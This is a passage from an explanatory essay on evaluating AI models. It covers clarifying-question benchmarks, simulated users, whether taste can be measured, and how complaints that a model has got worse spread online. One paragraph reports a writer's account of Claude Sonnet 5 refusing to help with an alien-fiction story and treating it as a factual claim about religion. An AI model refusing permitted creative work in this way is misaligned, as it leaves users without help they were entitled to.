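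GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's experiment, but in RegretBench it asked more than once per conversation and had one of the two best scores. The test questions came from different collections, but much of the difference is probably because RegretBench was set up for models to ask for clarification.

Ta and colleagues also measure regret, which is how far a model's score falls below that of a planning program that knows the possible meanings and the useful questions. They normalise regret so that 0 means doing as well as the planner and 1 means doing no better than answering immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.56, so it captured less than half of the benefit that good questions could bring.

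RegretBench treats all possible meanings of a request as equally likely and leaves out requests with one dominant reading. This makes it hard for a model to succeed by guessing, but it excludes the common case in which a model is 95% sure what the user means and should proceed without asking. A model could do well on RegretBench and still irritate its users by asking about things that are nearly certain.

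Which questions an agent asks matters as well as how many. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 underspecified programming tasks to find which kinds of missing information were linked to success. Details of the error message had the strongest link, and abstract statements of the goal had a weaker one. A score that counts every recovered detail equally would reward an agent for asking about details that make little difference.

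*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies goals that users leave out because they wrongly assume the system already knows them. In the paper's example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent and expects a card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The researchers tested models on formal planning problems, such as stacking blocks. They gave each model some of a person's goals and the plan that the person expected, then asked it to name all the goals.

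None of the models asked a question unless instructed to, but the original instructions were to name the goals, so the models had little reason to ask. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, recovered 75% of the hidden goals in its best type of problem, but it named exactly the right set in only 56% of cases. In another type, it recovered 55% of the goals but got the whole set right only 15% of the time. Asking questions first helped substantially in some types of problem. The models were all small, and another AI model played the person.

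### Rules the agent never saw

All these tests need someone to decide what the user meant, and that decision can be wrong when the request is unclear. AM-Bench's 0% success rate with missing constraints is an example. In its meeting-scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or a "validation packet", and the tool that opens the packet carries a warning that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests, but the scoring counts this as a violation.

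Even the version with vague constraints has this problem. It tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool's description no longer mentions that the packet contains any.

The result is still useful to people who write requests, because it shows that agents won't follow a rule they haven't been given, but it is poor evidence that the agents misunderstood anything. Questions wouldn't have helped much either. Judging from the estimates, agents asked one in only about one run in twenty when the constraints were missing, probably because they had no reason to suspect any existed.

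Some unstated rules do apply, such as not sending customers' passwords to a supplier. To improve the test, its designers could identify these rules by giving the shortened request to several experienced people who haven't seen the original. If nearly all of them avoid an action, it's fair to mark an agent down for taking it. If most of them take it, the designers should score something else, such as whether the agent checked before doing anything it couldn't undo.

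### Lucky guesses

If a request has two equally likely readings, a model that never notices the ambiguity will be right half the time. In Su and Cardie's experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 63.5% on the ambiguous questions when a correct answer to any one reading was enough, and 21.4% when it had to answer every reading correctly. Missing knowledge explains part of that difference, but the higher score doesn't show whether the model noticed more than one reading.

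A single failure can mislead in the same way. In *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026), the technology writer Andrew Grush describes working with Claude Sonnet 5 on a story in which aliens present lost writings that cast doubt on a religion. Grush reports that the model refused to help and kept treating the fiction as a factual claim, but went ahead without objecting when given the same prompts in a new conversation. Someone who had seen only one of these conversations would say either that the model misreads what people want or that it understands them, depending on which one they saw.

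Repeating each test helps show how consistently an agent succeeds. Across the six kinds of gap in AM-Bench, agents using the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three tries on 36.1% of tasks, but in all three tries on only 9.7%. Agents using NullClaw succeeded at least once on fewer tasks (28.1%) but in all three tries on more (12.1%).

A model that makes the same lucky guess every time will pass a repeated test, so a better test would use the same request in two situations that call for different answers. In one, the manager's earlier board papers are all a single page, and in the other they are full-length reports. A model that always writes a one-page summary gets one of the two right. A model that picks at random gets both right a quarter of the time, so it has a 1 in 256 chance of passing four pairs. RegretBench also varies the hidden meaning behind the same words, but it gives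 the model no clues about which meaning applies, so it mainly tests whether the model asks what the user meant.

### Simulated users

In most tests where a model can ask questions, another AI model plays the user and answers them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks. The same AI agent served them all. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% of the time with the easiest ones.

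Simulated customers tend to give all their details at the start, such as their full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. A real customer might just say they need help with a return under "Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to complain when something went wrong. An agent tested this way rarely has to deal with an unclear request, because the simulated customer has already provided most of the missing details.

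People also disagreed with the automatic scoring, which checks whether the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. They judged 71% of the "failed" conversations successful, and a third of the "successful" ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may sometimes be wrong, since a customer can be satisfied without noticing a mistake in the booking. But the database check also fails conversations that end in a different solution, even if it would have suited the customer just as well.

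More difficult simulated users can reveal differences between models that easy ones don't. In RegretBench, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.57 with a cooperative user. When the user sometimes gave contradictory answers, Qwen's score fell to 0.40 and Llama's to 0.49. But making a simulator realistic is harder than making it difficult. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved, but it resembled them less overall.

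The study recommends using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check that the agents rank in the same order. For unclear requests, those people should bring their own work. The participants in this study played customers from written instructions, which told them what to want.

### Finding out what one wants

The manager who asked for a shorter report may not know which version is best until they see it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind of tone, and the user doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

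Under the rule, *q* is close to zero, so the question isn't worth asking. A rough draft or three contrasting opening lines would be more useful, because people can often recognise what they want before they can describe it. Tests that delete information can't capture this, because their simulated users know the full answer from the start and can give it when asked.

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, from broad ("includes an animal") to specific ("includes a tabby cat"). The user can express a specific wish only after the model has suggested it or produced something close to it. The researchers then told two small models to help users discover what they wanted. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and the share of wishes discovered in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and the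 share discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The researchers also trained a model with this simulator. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, it left users more satisfied and took less of their time.

This simulator still has an answer key, because the whole tree exists before the conversation begins. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may decide what they want during the conversation, or change their minds. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that two people with similar aims may come to want different things because they saw different suggestions. If so, a record of what a user originally wanted can't serve as the answer key. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues found is a related problem.

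A better test would let people start with a vague aim of their own, write down what they want before and after the work, and judge the result again a week later. It would treat a quick sketch by the model as a way of asking what the user wants, and record how much of the user's time the process took. Researchers could also randomly show different first drafts to people with similar aims and compare what they ended up wanting, to see how much the model had shaped the outcome. The test still wouldn't settle how to judge between good results when no single answer is right, which is a question of taste.

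### Who is asking

Su and Cardie give "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" as an example of an ambiguous question, because the programme began on different dates in the United States and Britain. Someone in Leeds may not find it ambiguous. The chance *p* that a guess is right therefore depends on who is asking as well as on the question. A test that removes all information about the user can make a sensible guess impossible, and may then penalise a model for not making one.

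People also differ in how much they mind being asked questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was present and ready to answer questions, and in another that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs for the available user and 124 for the executive. The answers raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points for the available user and 16.7 for the executive. Neither style is better in general. The executive got fewer interruptions but somewhat lower quality, and another executive might have preferred the interruptions.

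A better test would describe the person making each request, including their location, job and some past work, and use different answer keys for different people. Some of these people should differ from what their background suggests, such as a British viewer who lives in Chicago, so that a model can't do well by stereotyping. The same request should also come from people who mind interruptions and people who don't.

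Evaluators should then break the results down by user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A good average score from simulated users could therefore hide misunderstandings that these speakers run into regularly.

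## What taste is and whether it can be measured

When people say that a model has taste, they mean that it chooses well when no rule decides the choice. For example, two summaries of the same report can contain the same facts and be the same length, but one opens with the decision the board has to make and the other with the history of the project. No rule requires either order, but the choice can make one summary better than the other.

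In prose, taste can mean cutting a cliché or ending a story a paragraph sooner. In design, it can mean using one typeface where a weaker designer would use four. In code, it can mean doing a ten-line job in ten lines instead of adding three layers of unnecessary structure, though both versions may pass the same tests. In research, it means picking a problem worth solving. *You can't skip exploration* calls research taste a learned feel for the value of information. The value of information also determines whether a clarifying question is worth asking.

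Taste covers both making good work and judging it. A critic can recognise a good novel without being able to write one, and a model might reliably pick the better of two drafts without being able to write a good one itself. Asking experts to compare models' work tests what the models make. To test a model's judgment, researchers can ask it to choose between two pieces of work.

### The argument over the word

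In February 2026 the investor Paul Graham wrote that taste would matter more once anyone could make anything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called taste "a new core skill". Celine Nguyen quotes both in *Why We Like Things*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, and observes that people who invoke taste often don't explain what it is. Many of them expect AI to write novels and prove theorems, yet seem sure that taste will stay human. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that this seems wrong, because models already learn judgements of taste from criticism and from people's ratings of their answers.

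In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa (2026) compares the AI industry's use of the word "taste" to Steve Jobs's remark in the 1990s that Microsoft had "absolutely no taste". Microsoft was winning the PC market at the time, and taste was an advantage Jobs could claim without pointing to sales.

Nguyen treats taste as something people learn, partly by looking at a lot of work and partly by explaining their preferences to others. In 1835 the politician William Ewart persuaded Parliament to investigate how to improve British taste, because French luxury goods were outselling British ones. The investigation led to a network of public design schools. A century later, at Black Mountain College in North Carolina, Josef Albers had students criticise one another's work before the teacher did. If people can learn taste, a teacher must have some way of telling that a student has improved.

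### Hume's judges

A feeling of pleasure can't be false, yet nearly everyone thinks that some writers are better than others. David Hume addressed this problem in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He argued that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, meaning people with good sense and fine perception who have practised judging, have compared many works and are free of prejudice.

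Hume adapts a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom, which shows that the two men had noticed something real that the others missed.

Critics accuse Hume of arguing in a circle, because we seem to recognise good judges by their liking for good works, and good works by the approval of good judges. One reply is that we can check a judge's qualities without first deciding which works are good. We can test whether a reader notices a change of narrator, ask how many novels they have read and find out whether they are friends with the author. This doesn't remove the circle entirely, since someone still has to decide which novels count as useful practice. Hume also points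 out that readers in very different countries and centuries have admired Homer, which no single group's prejudice could easily explain.

Another objection comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people's tastes follow their social class. Nguyen finds this too cynical, but it matters for measurement, since trained judges might agree only because they attended the same schools. Researchers can test this by recruiting judges with different training.

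Hume didn't expect even ideal judges to rank all good works in the same order. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought none of these preferences mistaken.

### Knowing more than one can say

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. *But where does taste come from?* quotes another blog post that defines taste as the ability to tell good from bad "without necessarily being able to explain why". Moussa, who makes art with code, has struggled to work with AI agents and suspects the cause is a sense of taste that is hard to put into words. An agent needs instructions at the start, but Moussa finds out what to make by making it.

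If Polanyi is right, any list of criteria that experts write down will leave out some of what they use. Their judgement can still be measured, just as a researcher can record which faces a person recognises without knowing how the person recognises them. But unexplained judgements are harder to trust, because an editor who can't say why one story is better may have noticed a real difference in quality or may simply like the author.

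### How much judges agree

If taste has a standard of Hume's kind, practised judges should agree more often than chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two editors choose the better passage in each of many pairs and agree on 70% of the pairs, when chance would produce 50% agreement. Then κ = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

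Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. If both editors choose the shorter passage 80% of the time for unrelated reasons, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Agreement of 70% would then give a κ of only 0.06.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report agreement (κ) within two groups who compared human and AI prose without knowing which was which. The groups were 28 writers, nearly all trained in leading American graduate writing programmes, and 516 college-educated general readers. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025), two experienced judges rated 30 projects from hackathons, events at which teams build something in a short time.

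| Judges | What they judged | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality of human prose and prompted AI prose | 0.41 |
| Trained writers | Quality of human prose and specially trained AI prose | 0.67 |
| General readers | Quality of human prose and prompted AI prose | 0.08 |
| General readers | Quality of human prose and specially trained AI prose | 0.12 |
| Hackathon judges | Usefulness of projects | 0.53 |
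| Hackathon judges | Novelty of projects | 0.18 |

The hackathon figures come from the coarsest rating scale. On the finest scale, κ fell to 0.12 for usefulness and 0.04 for novelty, partly because this form of κ treats slightly different ratings as complete disagreement.

When several people give scores, researchers often report an intraclass correlation instead. One common version estimates how reliable the panel's average score is, from 0 to 1. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports 0.44 for four industry experts who rated creative proposals. *CLIN* (2026) reports between 0.40 and 0.56 for five annotators who rated short Persian literary texts, depending on which quality they were rating.

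These figures overstate how reliable a single judge is, because averaging across judges removes some of the noise. If one judge's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* judges is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If an average of four experts has a reliability of 0.44, each expert alone has a reliability of about 0.16, and it would take about 20 such experts to reach 0.8.

Judges also disagree with themselves. Robert Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) describes a test in which expert judges unknowingly received three samples from the same bottle among 30 wines. Only about one judge in ten scored all three samples within a single medal category. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

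Such inconsistency limits how far two people can agree. If two judges with identical tastes each make a slip in 18% of comparisons, they will agree about 70% of the time, when both are right or both slip. Their κ will be about 0.41, the same as the trained writers' figure for prompted AI prose. A low κ alone therefore can't show whether judges have different tastes or are just inconsistent. Asking them to judge some of the same pairs again a few weeks later would help separate the two.

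### Blind comparisons by experts

In the prose experiment, the trained writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers then judged pairs of passages, but never their own. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time.

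The experts agreed with one another more in this second round, although their overall preference between human and AI writing was more balanced. This can happen because judges can agree closely about which passage in each pair is better while preferring the human passage in some pairs and the AI passage in others.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts disliked. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more detectable a prompted passage was, the less the experts liked it. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, explain about 16% of that link, so most of it remains unexplained.

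General readers didn't share the experts' dislike, and preferred the quality of the AI's writing even before fine-tuning. They mostly explained their choices by how clear or easy to follow a passage was, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters. A panel's verdict therefore depends heavily on who is on it. All the experts lived in the United States and most had similar training, so Bourdieu's explanation of their agreement remains possible. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also early by late 2026 standards.

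In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. This may have been a way of coping with an unwelcome result. But if a reader values a letter partly because a person meant it, a blind comparison will miss that, since it hides who wrote the letter.

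In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 professionals judge AI-made advertisements, brand images, videos, landing pages and desktop apps in blind comparisons at three stages, from first ideas to final corrections. The leading model changed between stages in four of the five fields. For landing pages, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 led at the ideas stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro led once the page had to follow a design system, and Claude led again for the final edits.

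Kendall's W measures how closely several judges agree when they rank the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five judges, even random rankings give an average of 0.2. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 at the final stage, where judges could point to faults such as bad typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the final stage, all the models produced working pages, and the judges increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

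Hopkins and colleagues conclude that professionals agree about checkable faults and legitimately differ about taste. The judges' comments support this, but some of the measured disagreement could come from inconsistent judging, and each field had only about five judges. If Hopkins and colleagues are right, expert panels will agree less as models improve, because fewer outputs will contain faults that everyone can see.

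### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria on which a judge scores a piece of work. The scores show why the work did well or badly, and judges agree most on criteria that are close to factual. The hackathon judges agreed much more on usefulness than on novelty. The designers in Hopkins and colleagues' study agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on its visual appeal.

Someone must then combine the scores, and the choice of weights can determine which answer wins, as it did for the student and the developer who compared the same two answers. The creativity score in *Too Late to Prune* weights originality at 70% and appropriateness and elaboration at 15% each, so an original but unsuitable proposal can outscore a more suitable but less original one.

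One person's weights may also change from case to case. A researcher might normally value novelty but ignore it when an experiment looks unlikely to work. A rubric can include such exceptions once somebody notices them, but Polanyi's point suggests that the list will never be complete. Adding detail may also make judges agree less, since the hackathon judges' κ was lower on finer scales.

### AI judges

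An AI judge, usually given a rubric, can compare thousands of pairs for far less money than an expert panel. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether an AI judge's choices match those of experienced people. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

Researchers working alone agreed with others' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was no better overall, at 49%, but it reached 68% among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

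To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. The best AI judge, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model's result could be explained by chance. With so few pairs, Fable 5's margin of error is about 10 points. Its agreement rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum.

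Changing the order of the proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question used to generate them, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

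Using several AI judges helps somewhat. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used three models to rate creative analogies and combinations of ideas, and one of the researchers rated a sample without seeing the models' ratings. The researcher agreed with the majority of the models 66% of the time, and 75% of the time when the models were unanimous.

An AI judge can also have firm preferences that have little to do with quality. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented city names, using 50 versions of the question. All five models preferred larger numbers, choosing them in 70% to 79% of comparisons. Most also favoured names that begin with a vowel. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever baby name came first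 82% of the time. Small changes in the question could strengthen or weaken such preferences. An AI judge's verdicts could therefore be very consistent without measuring taste.

### Predicting later recognition

Another approach is to wait and see which work people come to value, then train a model to predict it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and uses citations to measure impact. It cites Hume's joint verdict in support. From 2.1 million papers, the researchers made about 720,000 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. Their model reads the two titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

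The best version was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the same paper in both orders. The model did about as well on papers published after those it trained on (83.1%), and it also predicted which of two conference submissions had received better reviews (88.5%), so it learned more than which old papers were famous. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without the training, which suggests that the training gave a small model an ability that larger ones already had.

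The result doesn't show that AI has better taste in research than the experts in Baig and colleagues' study, because the two tests measure different things and pairs with a large citation gap are easier to judge than close ones. Citations can come from anyone who publishes, not only from the practised and unprejudiced judges Hume required, and people often cite a paper because it is famous or supplies a useful tool. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that important work may gather few citations at first. This problem is worse when citations are counted over a short period. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months, which favours topics that were already fashionable.

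Tong and colleagues also used their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. Its ideas beat the untrained version's in 81.5% of comparisons. But other AI models made those comparisons, and nobody carried out the research, so we don't know whether the ideas were good.

Citations can at best reflect a community's taste. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to learn the taste of individual researchers. The system scores proposals on six criteria, such as novelty and depth, starting from a general estimate of how people weigh them. It then uses a researcher's choices from 15 pairs to adjust the weights and add rules for special cases.

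On new pairs, the system scored 0.69 for seven quantum-computing researchers, where 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly with each pair shown in both orders. A model given only the 15 earlier choices scored 0.48, but the general estimate scored 0.68 before any personal adjustment. With ten new pairs per researcher, personalisation added the equivalent of about one correct pair out of 70. The study is therefore weaker evidence that 15 choices are enough to learn someone's taste than it is that tastes differ. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so no single ranking could have matched both.

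### What is impossible and what is only expensive

Taste has no answer key, so tests of it can't be marked automatically. A panel's verdict can still be a measurement if a second panel of similar people would reach the same verdict. Checking this is feasible but takes more judges.

Disagreement is a more serious problem, although some of it is avoidable. Baig and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons their researchers gave when discussing their disagreements. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know about earlier work or was unsure how closely the proposal had to answer the question. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that later research could settle, such as whether a technique would work more widely. Only 21% came from weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

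People value different things in creative work, and more careful reading won't change that. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats these differences as a permanent part of creative evaluation, not as errors. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses similar differences to explain why studies of AI fiction reach opposite conclusions. It finds that one group of readers, mostly experts, gives more weight to themes, expressive style and a story's emotional arc. Evaluators can account for this by reporting each group's preferences separately, much as people who vibe-test a model already apply their own criteria.

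Evaluators can't always combine judges' preferences into one ranking. Suppose one judge ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A majority will therefore disagree with part of any ranking the evaluator publishes, and adding more judges with the same mix of preferences won't help.

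Experts can't fully state their criteria, which limits rubrics but not methods that learn from choices. A model can learn to predict an editor's decisions without anyone writing down the rules, just as software can learn to recognise faces. But nobody may know what the model has learned. It might be responding to good structure or only to length, and the results could look the same until someone tests it on stories that are short but well structured.

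Judgments of taste also depend on the whole work. A plain sentence that works after three ornate ones may be dull after three plain ones, and it may take months of changes to a program to learn whether it was organised well. A judge can't tell from a 450-word passage whether a novel's ending works. If twenty judges each spent eight hours on each of ten novels, the test would take 1,600 hours, which explains why researchers use short passages, though the longer test is possible in principle.

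The hardest problem is that people tire of a style once it becomes common. Nguyen argues that when one taste dominates, a backlash usually follows. The editor Gordon Lish cut most of Raymond Carver's stories by half and helped make Carver famous. Lish also influenced other writers, whose work came to look alike, and the critic Sven Birkerts later complained that nearly all of them produced slight, fragmented work.

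A popular model can cause the same fatigue much faster. Suppose a striking phrase appears in a fifth of its answers. A judge who reads two answers has only a 4% chance of seeing it twice, but someone who reads 50 answers a week will see it about ten times. The judge may find the phrase lively while the user finds it unbearable, and both would be reporting their experience accurately. Evaluators could detect this by having the same people rate a model's answers over several weeks, or by showing judges 50 answers at once and asking how varied they are.

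Such tests can measure how quickly one person tires of a style, but not how readers will feel about it once it is widespread. A high score may lead more people to use the model, which spreads the style and may change what people think of it. This goes beyond Goodhart's law because it could happen even if no company had trained for the score. A measurement of taste can therefore go out of date even when neither the model nor the judges' ability has changed.

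### The case for measuring taste

A measurement of taste should give similar results when someone repeats it and predict something beyond the test itself. It doesn't have to explain taste or please everyone. Some existing methods already meet much of this standard. Trained writers who didn't know which passages were written by humans agreed with each other far more than chance would predict (κ = 0.67), and a model trained only on citations could predict what conference reviewers would prefer. Evaluators can average the judgments of more people when single judges are unreliable. They can also measure each group separately if groups value different things.

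Teachers, editors and research funders already rely on trained preferences when they decide whose work is better, and they seldom check how consistent those preferences are. OpenAI's testers used the same kind of judgement when some of them felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Sceptics can object that all this measures preference rather than taste, but judgements that are recorded, blind and repeated draw on the same human preferences as these everyday decisions and have fewer ways to go wrong.

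This argument favors reporting specific results over an overall "taste score". For example, another panel could check a finding that trained American writers preferred the fine-tuned model's short passages 62% of the time. The claim that a model has good taste is harder to check because it leaves out who judged the model, on what kind of work, and how much of its writing they had already seen.

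## How anecdotes become a community verdict

In autumn 2026, people on Reddit complained that Google's Gemini was getting "dumber". The technology site Android Authority wrote about the complaints and then asked its readers whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reported in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that more than 1,200 people voted and over 60% said yes. Someone who reads that headline and then gets a poor answer from Gemini can easily attribute it to the model getting worse.

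Even if everyone involved was honest, people who had seen Gemini fail had more reason to vote than people who hadn't. The poll also collected impressions without comparing the old Gemini with the new one. The results would probably have been much the same if Gemini hadn't changed and only the complaints had spread.

### Bad weeks without a change

Suppose a model never changes and succeeds at 80% of the tasks people give it. Someone who does 20 tasks a week should expect about four failures. The chance of exactly *k* failures is C(20, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks fail. Adding this up for *k* from 8 to 20 gives about a 3.2% chance of eight or more failures in a week.

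In any given week, about 32,000 out of a million such users will therefore see at least twice the usual number of failures. Nearly all of them had a better week just before, so they can sincerely say that the model used to work and now doesn't. The next week, the same thing happens to about 32,000 others. Over three months, about a third of all users have at least one such week.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, like coin tosses. In practice, someone may spend a week on one difficult bug and fail at it repeatedly, so bad weeks are probably more common than the calculated rate.

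Even more users, about 69,000 of the million, have a lucky week with at most one failure, but they have little to post about. If one unlucky user in a hundred writes about the experience, about 320 stories of decline appear each week, even though the model hasn't changed. Among 100,000 readers who can vote on a story, about 3,200 have just had a bad week themselves and will recognise it. Those who had an ordinary week have little reason to vote either way, so the story rises up the page.

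In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts made on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. The posts came from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once. On a typical day, around half the posts were by people posting there for the first time, so a small group of habitual complainers doesn't explain the forum's mood. Readers mostly see single stories from different strangers, which makes the stories look like independent evidence.

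The topics people post about also differ from the tasks they use models for. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% of the forum in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, though people surely hadn't stopped using ChatGPT to write code. Dai and colleagues suggest that people stopped finding it remarkable, or moved to more specialised forums. As people get used to a model's successes, they post about them less, but they still find failures worth mentioning.

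### One word for many troubles

In video games, to "nerf" a weapon is to weaken it in an update. People who say a company has nerfed a model usually mean that the company weakened it secretly. The word is popular partly because it can describe almost any problem with a model.

The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collects a week of Reddit complaints from late August. Users said that Perplexity's answers had become shorter and Claude had become terse. They also said that DeepSeek seemed worse through some providers and cost more, that Google had "abandoned" a Gemini model people liked, and that OpenAI's coding tool Codex had tighter usage limits. A usage limit doesn't make any answer worse, and a model can seem worse through one provider because of how that provider runs it. The blog presents the complaints as one trend, in which AI tools are "quietly doing less", although they involve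 different companies and different kinds of problem.

App reviews show the same habit over a longer period. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version available when each was written. Average ratings rose and fell from version to version with no consistent trend, yet reviewers repeatedly wrote "worse every update" and "bring back old C.AI". They complained about login failures, advertisements, content filters and lost memory as well as conversation quality. Someone who finds a new annoyance after each update may feel that the app only gets worse, even if other things improved.

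Once people share an explanation for a model's failures, it changes how they interpret the failures they see themselves. A user who might have blamed a wrong answer on a vague prompt or a hard task now sees it as another sign that the model has been nerfed.

### What a hundred reports are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's mind:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

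The likelihood ratio of a complaint is the chance of seeing it if the model has got worse, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model hasn't. Suppose each complaint is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model has got worse, which is odds of 1 to 19.

Readers can combine independent reports that a model has changed by multiplying their likelihood ratios. A report that only repeats an earlier one adds no evidence. Its author would have written it whether or not the model had changed, so its ratio is 1.

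| Reports the reader sees | Combined ratio | Belief that the model got worse |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| One report and 99 copies of it | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Ten independent reports, each copied nine times | 2.6 | 12% |
| A hundred independent reports | 13,781 | 99.9% |

On the screen, the last three cases look identical.

People who read a report that a model has declined more often become suspicious and then have a bad week of their own than copy the report outright. If a bad week means eight or more failures in 20 tasks, the chance of one is 3.2% when the model's success rate is still 80% and 10.2% when it has dropped to 75%. A bad week therefore multiplies the odds of such a drop by about 3.2. A user who was 5% sure of the decline beforehand should now be 14% sure. A user who was already 50% sure because of a popular thread will be 76% sure after the same week. The second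 user is far more likely to post, and the next reader will count that post as fresh evidence, although much of the confidence in it came from the original thread.

Even independent complaints prove little if readers don't know how many to expect. If one unlucky user in a hundred posts, the unchanged model gets about 320 complaints a week and the weakened one about 1,020. A reader who knew this and saw 320 complaints should conclude that the model hadn't changed. But if a news story persuaded three unlucky users in a hundred to post, the unchanged model would get about 960 complaints, nearly as many as a real decline would have produced.

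### What happens when people can see others' choices

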